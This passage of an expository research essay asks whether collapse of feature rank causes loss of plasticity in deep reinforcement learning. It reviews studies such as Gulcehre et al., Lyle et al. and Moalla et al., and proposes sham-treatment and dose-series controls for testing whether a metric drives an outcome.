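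The penalty can also fall without any change in rank. Dividing every feature by ten and compensating in the next layer makes the penalty 100 times smaller. Some of the benefit could therefore come from keeping the features small.

#### The link in a wider search

*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) tested the link between feature rank and performance on recorded data with many more settings. In a narrow search over learning rates for one algorithm, agents with higher feature rank did better. In a broad search, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed rank matched the best scores from the narrow search, and some with high rank played badly.

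The activation function explains much of the link between rank and score. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and it is called dead if its input is always negative. Each dead unit lowers the highest rank the layer can reach, and high learning rates kill more units. Units with the smooth tanh function don't die in this way. On the game Gravitar, ReLU agents with above-median rank outscored the other ReLU agents by 1.15 on a normalised scale, but the gap was only 0.19 for tanh agents. On Asterix, the gaps were 0.09 and 0.01. Gulcehre and colleagues call these differences treatment effects, but they sorted agents by rank rather than setting it, so dead units could be causing both low rank and low scores. In a separate comparison, switching from ReLU to tanh raised feature rank by 67 on average without reliably improving performance.

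The meaning of low rank also changed during training. Rank collapsed harmlessly within the first few updates, rose as the agent learned complex behaviour, and sometimes collapsed again along with the score. An agent with low rank might therefore have learned too little or trained for too long. When Gulcehre and colleagues used rank to choose a learning rate, it worked better than a count of dead units after 2 million steps but worse after 20 million.

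Gulcehre and colleagues also raised rank with an auxiliary loss called CURL, which trains the network to recognise altered versions of the same game image. Giving this loss a weight of about 1 prevented the collapse but lowered scores, while moderate weights changed neither very much. Agents that simply imitated the recorded player had much higher rank than DQN agents, but they scored lower and coped less well with shifted or rescaled game images.

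### Loss of plasticity

Later work moved from game scores to plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning when its data or targets change. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) measured it directly in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*. They trained 128 DQN agents on tasks built from image datasets and paused every 5,000 steps. At each pause, they trained a copy of the network for 2,000 steps on each of ten random functions and recorded the remaining error. They resumed main training from the saved weights, so the test did not affect the agent.

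Feature rank correlated positively with plasticity under some reward structures and negatively under others. Weight size, weight rank and the number of inactive units showed similar reversals. These reversals rule out using rank as a general measure of plasticity. Lyle and colleagues go a little too far in arguing that a quantity whose correlation changes sign can't cause plasticity loss, since another difference between the tasks could hide a real effect of rank. The most effective treatments were architectural changes that made the loss easier to optimise, such as layer normalisation.

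Feature rank and plasticity do not always fall together. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) reports that a tanh network eventually lost plasticity while its feature rank stayed constant, and that penalties on the weights preserved plasticity in some problems even though feature rank fell. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025), networks with the CReLU activation function had the highest rank in every setting, including those where they lost a lot of plasticity.

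When collapse is extreme, however, an agent can't play a complex game well. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele et al., 2024) studied PPO, a method that trains a policy for choosing actions alongside a value network that estimates future reward. Reusing each batch of data for more epochs made the policy's feature rank fall faster, and in some cases rank and performance collapsed together. In those cases, nearly all the units in the policy's last hidden layer had died, so it gave the same action probabilities in every situation. In most environments, the value network's rank fell only after the policy had begun to fail and rewards had become rarer. A correlation between that rank and performance would therefore be little evidence about whether raising the rank would help.

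Moalla and colleagues reduced the collapse by penalizing changes in the policy's features between updates. The penalty also limits how fast the policy itself can change, so the improvement can't be credited to rank alone. *FIRE* (2026) has the same problem. It resets weight matrices W to make ‖WᵀW − I‖² small, and proves that a smaller value goes with higher effective rank, but also with fewer dormant neurons and a smoother loss. Any of these might help.

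Researchers have not settled whether rank collapse causes plasticity loss or is a symptom of it. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) leaves the question open, and *AltNet* (2025) says the precise cause of plasticity loss remains unknown. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) describes several mechanisms, including units that still pass on gradients but have become effectively linear. Even so, *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning* (2026) treats higher rank as good for plasticity, and *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists low effective rank among the prominent ways to detect plasticity loss.

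### Separating the score from the treatment

A drug trial uses a sham treatment to separate the drug's effect from the other effects of taking it. The equivalent control for a metric should change the score without changing the model's behaviour. In a network without normalisation layers, the rescaling of ReLU units described under Fisher information would work, because rescaling some units more than others changes the layer's spectrum but not the network's outputs. A researcher could choose the scaling factors to raise effective rank by as much as a regulariser does.

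The sham can't change accuracy at first, so it is most useful for studying outcomes that depend on later changes to the model, such as further training or quantization. If the regulariser preserves plasticity and the sham does not, a higher score is not enough to produce the benefit. If both preserve it, the score may matter, but rescaling also changes how quickly each weight learns. A second sham, with rescaling factors of similar size that leave effective rank unchanged, would help distinguish these explanations. Another test is to apply the regulariser while a second penalty holds the score at its old value. If the benefit remains, something other than a higher score must have produced it.

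A dose series applies the treatment at several strengths, including zero, with several random seeds at each. The researcher should plot the outcome against the score each model reached, since a stronger treatment may do more than raise the score. Moalla and colleagues varied the number of epochs, which changes the amount of training more directly than it changes rank. The CURL series comes closer to varying rank itself, and its strongest dose protected rank but lowered performance. Two unrelated treatments make the test harder to pass, because models with equal scores should then have equal outcomes whichever treatment they received. Nakamura's toy networks failed that test even with a single treatment, since two of them had the same rank but very different robustness.

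The outcome also has to be measured independently of the score. A more even spectrum after training with a covariance penalty shows only that the optimiser worked. Lyle and colleagues' random functions are a good example to follow, because they test the ability to learn and appear in neither the metric nor the training loss. For a claim about safety, the equivalent might be the refusal rate under a named attack, on prompts not used for training or for choosing the regulariser's strength. None of the studies above appears to combine such an outcome with both a sham and a dose series. Testing four strengths and two shams on a small model, with five seeds each, would take 30 training runs, far fewer than the 128 agents Lyle and colleagues trained.
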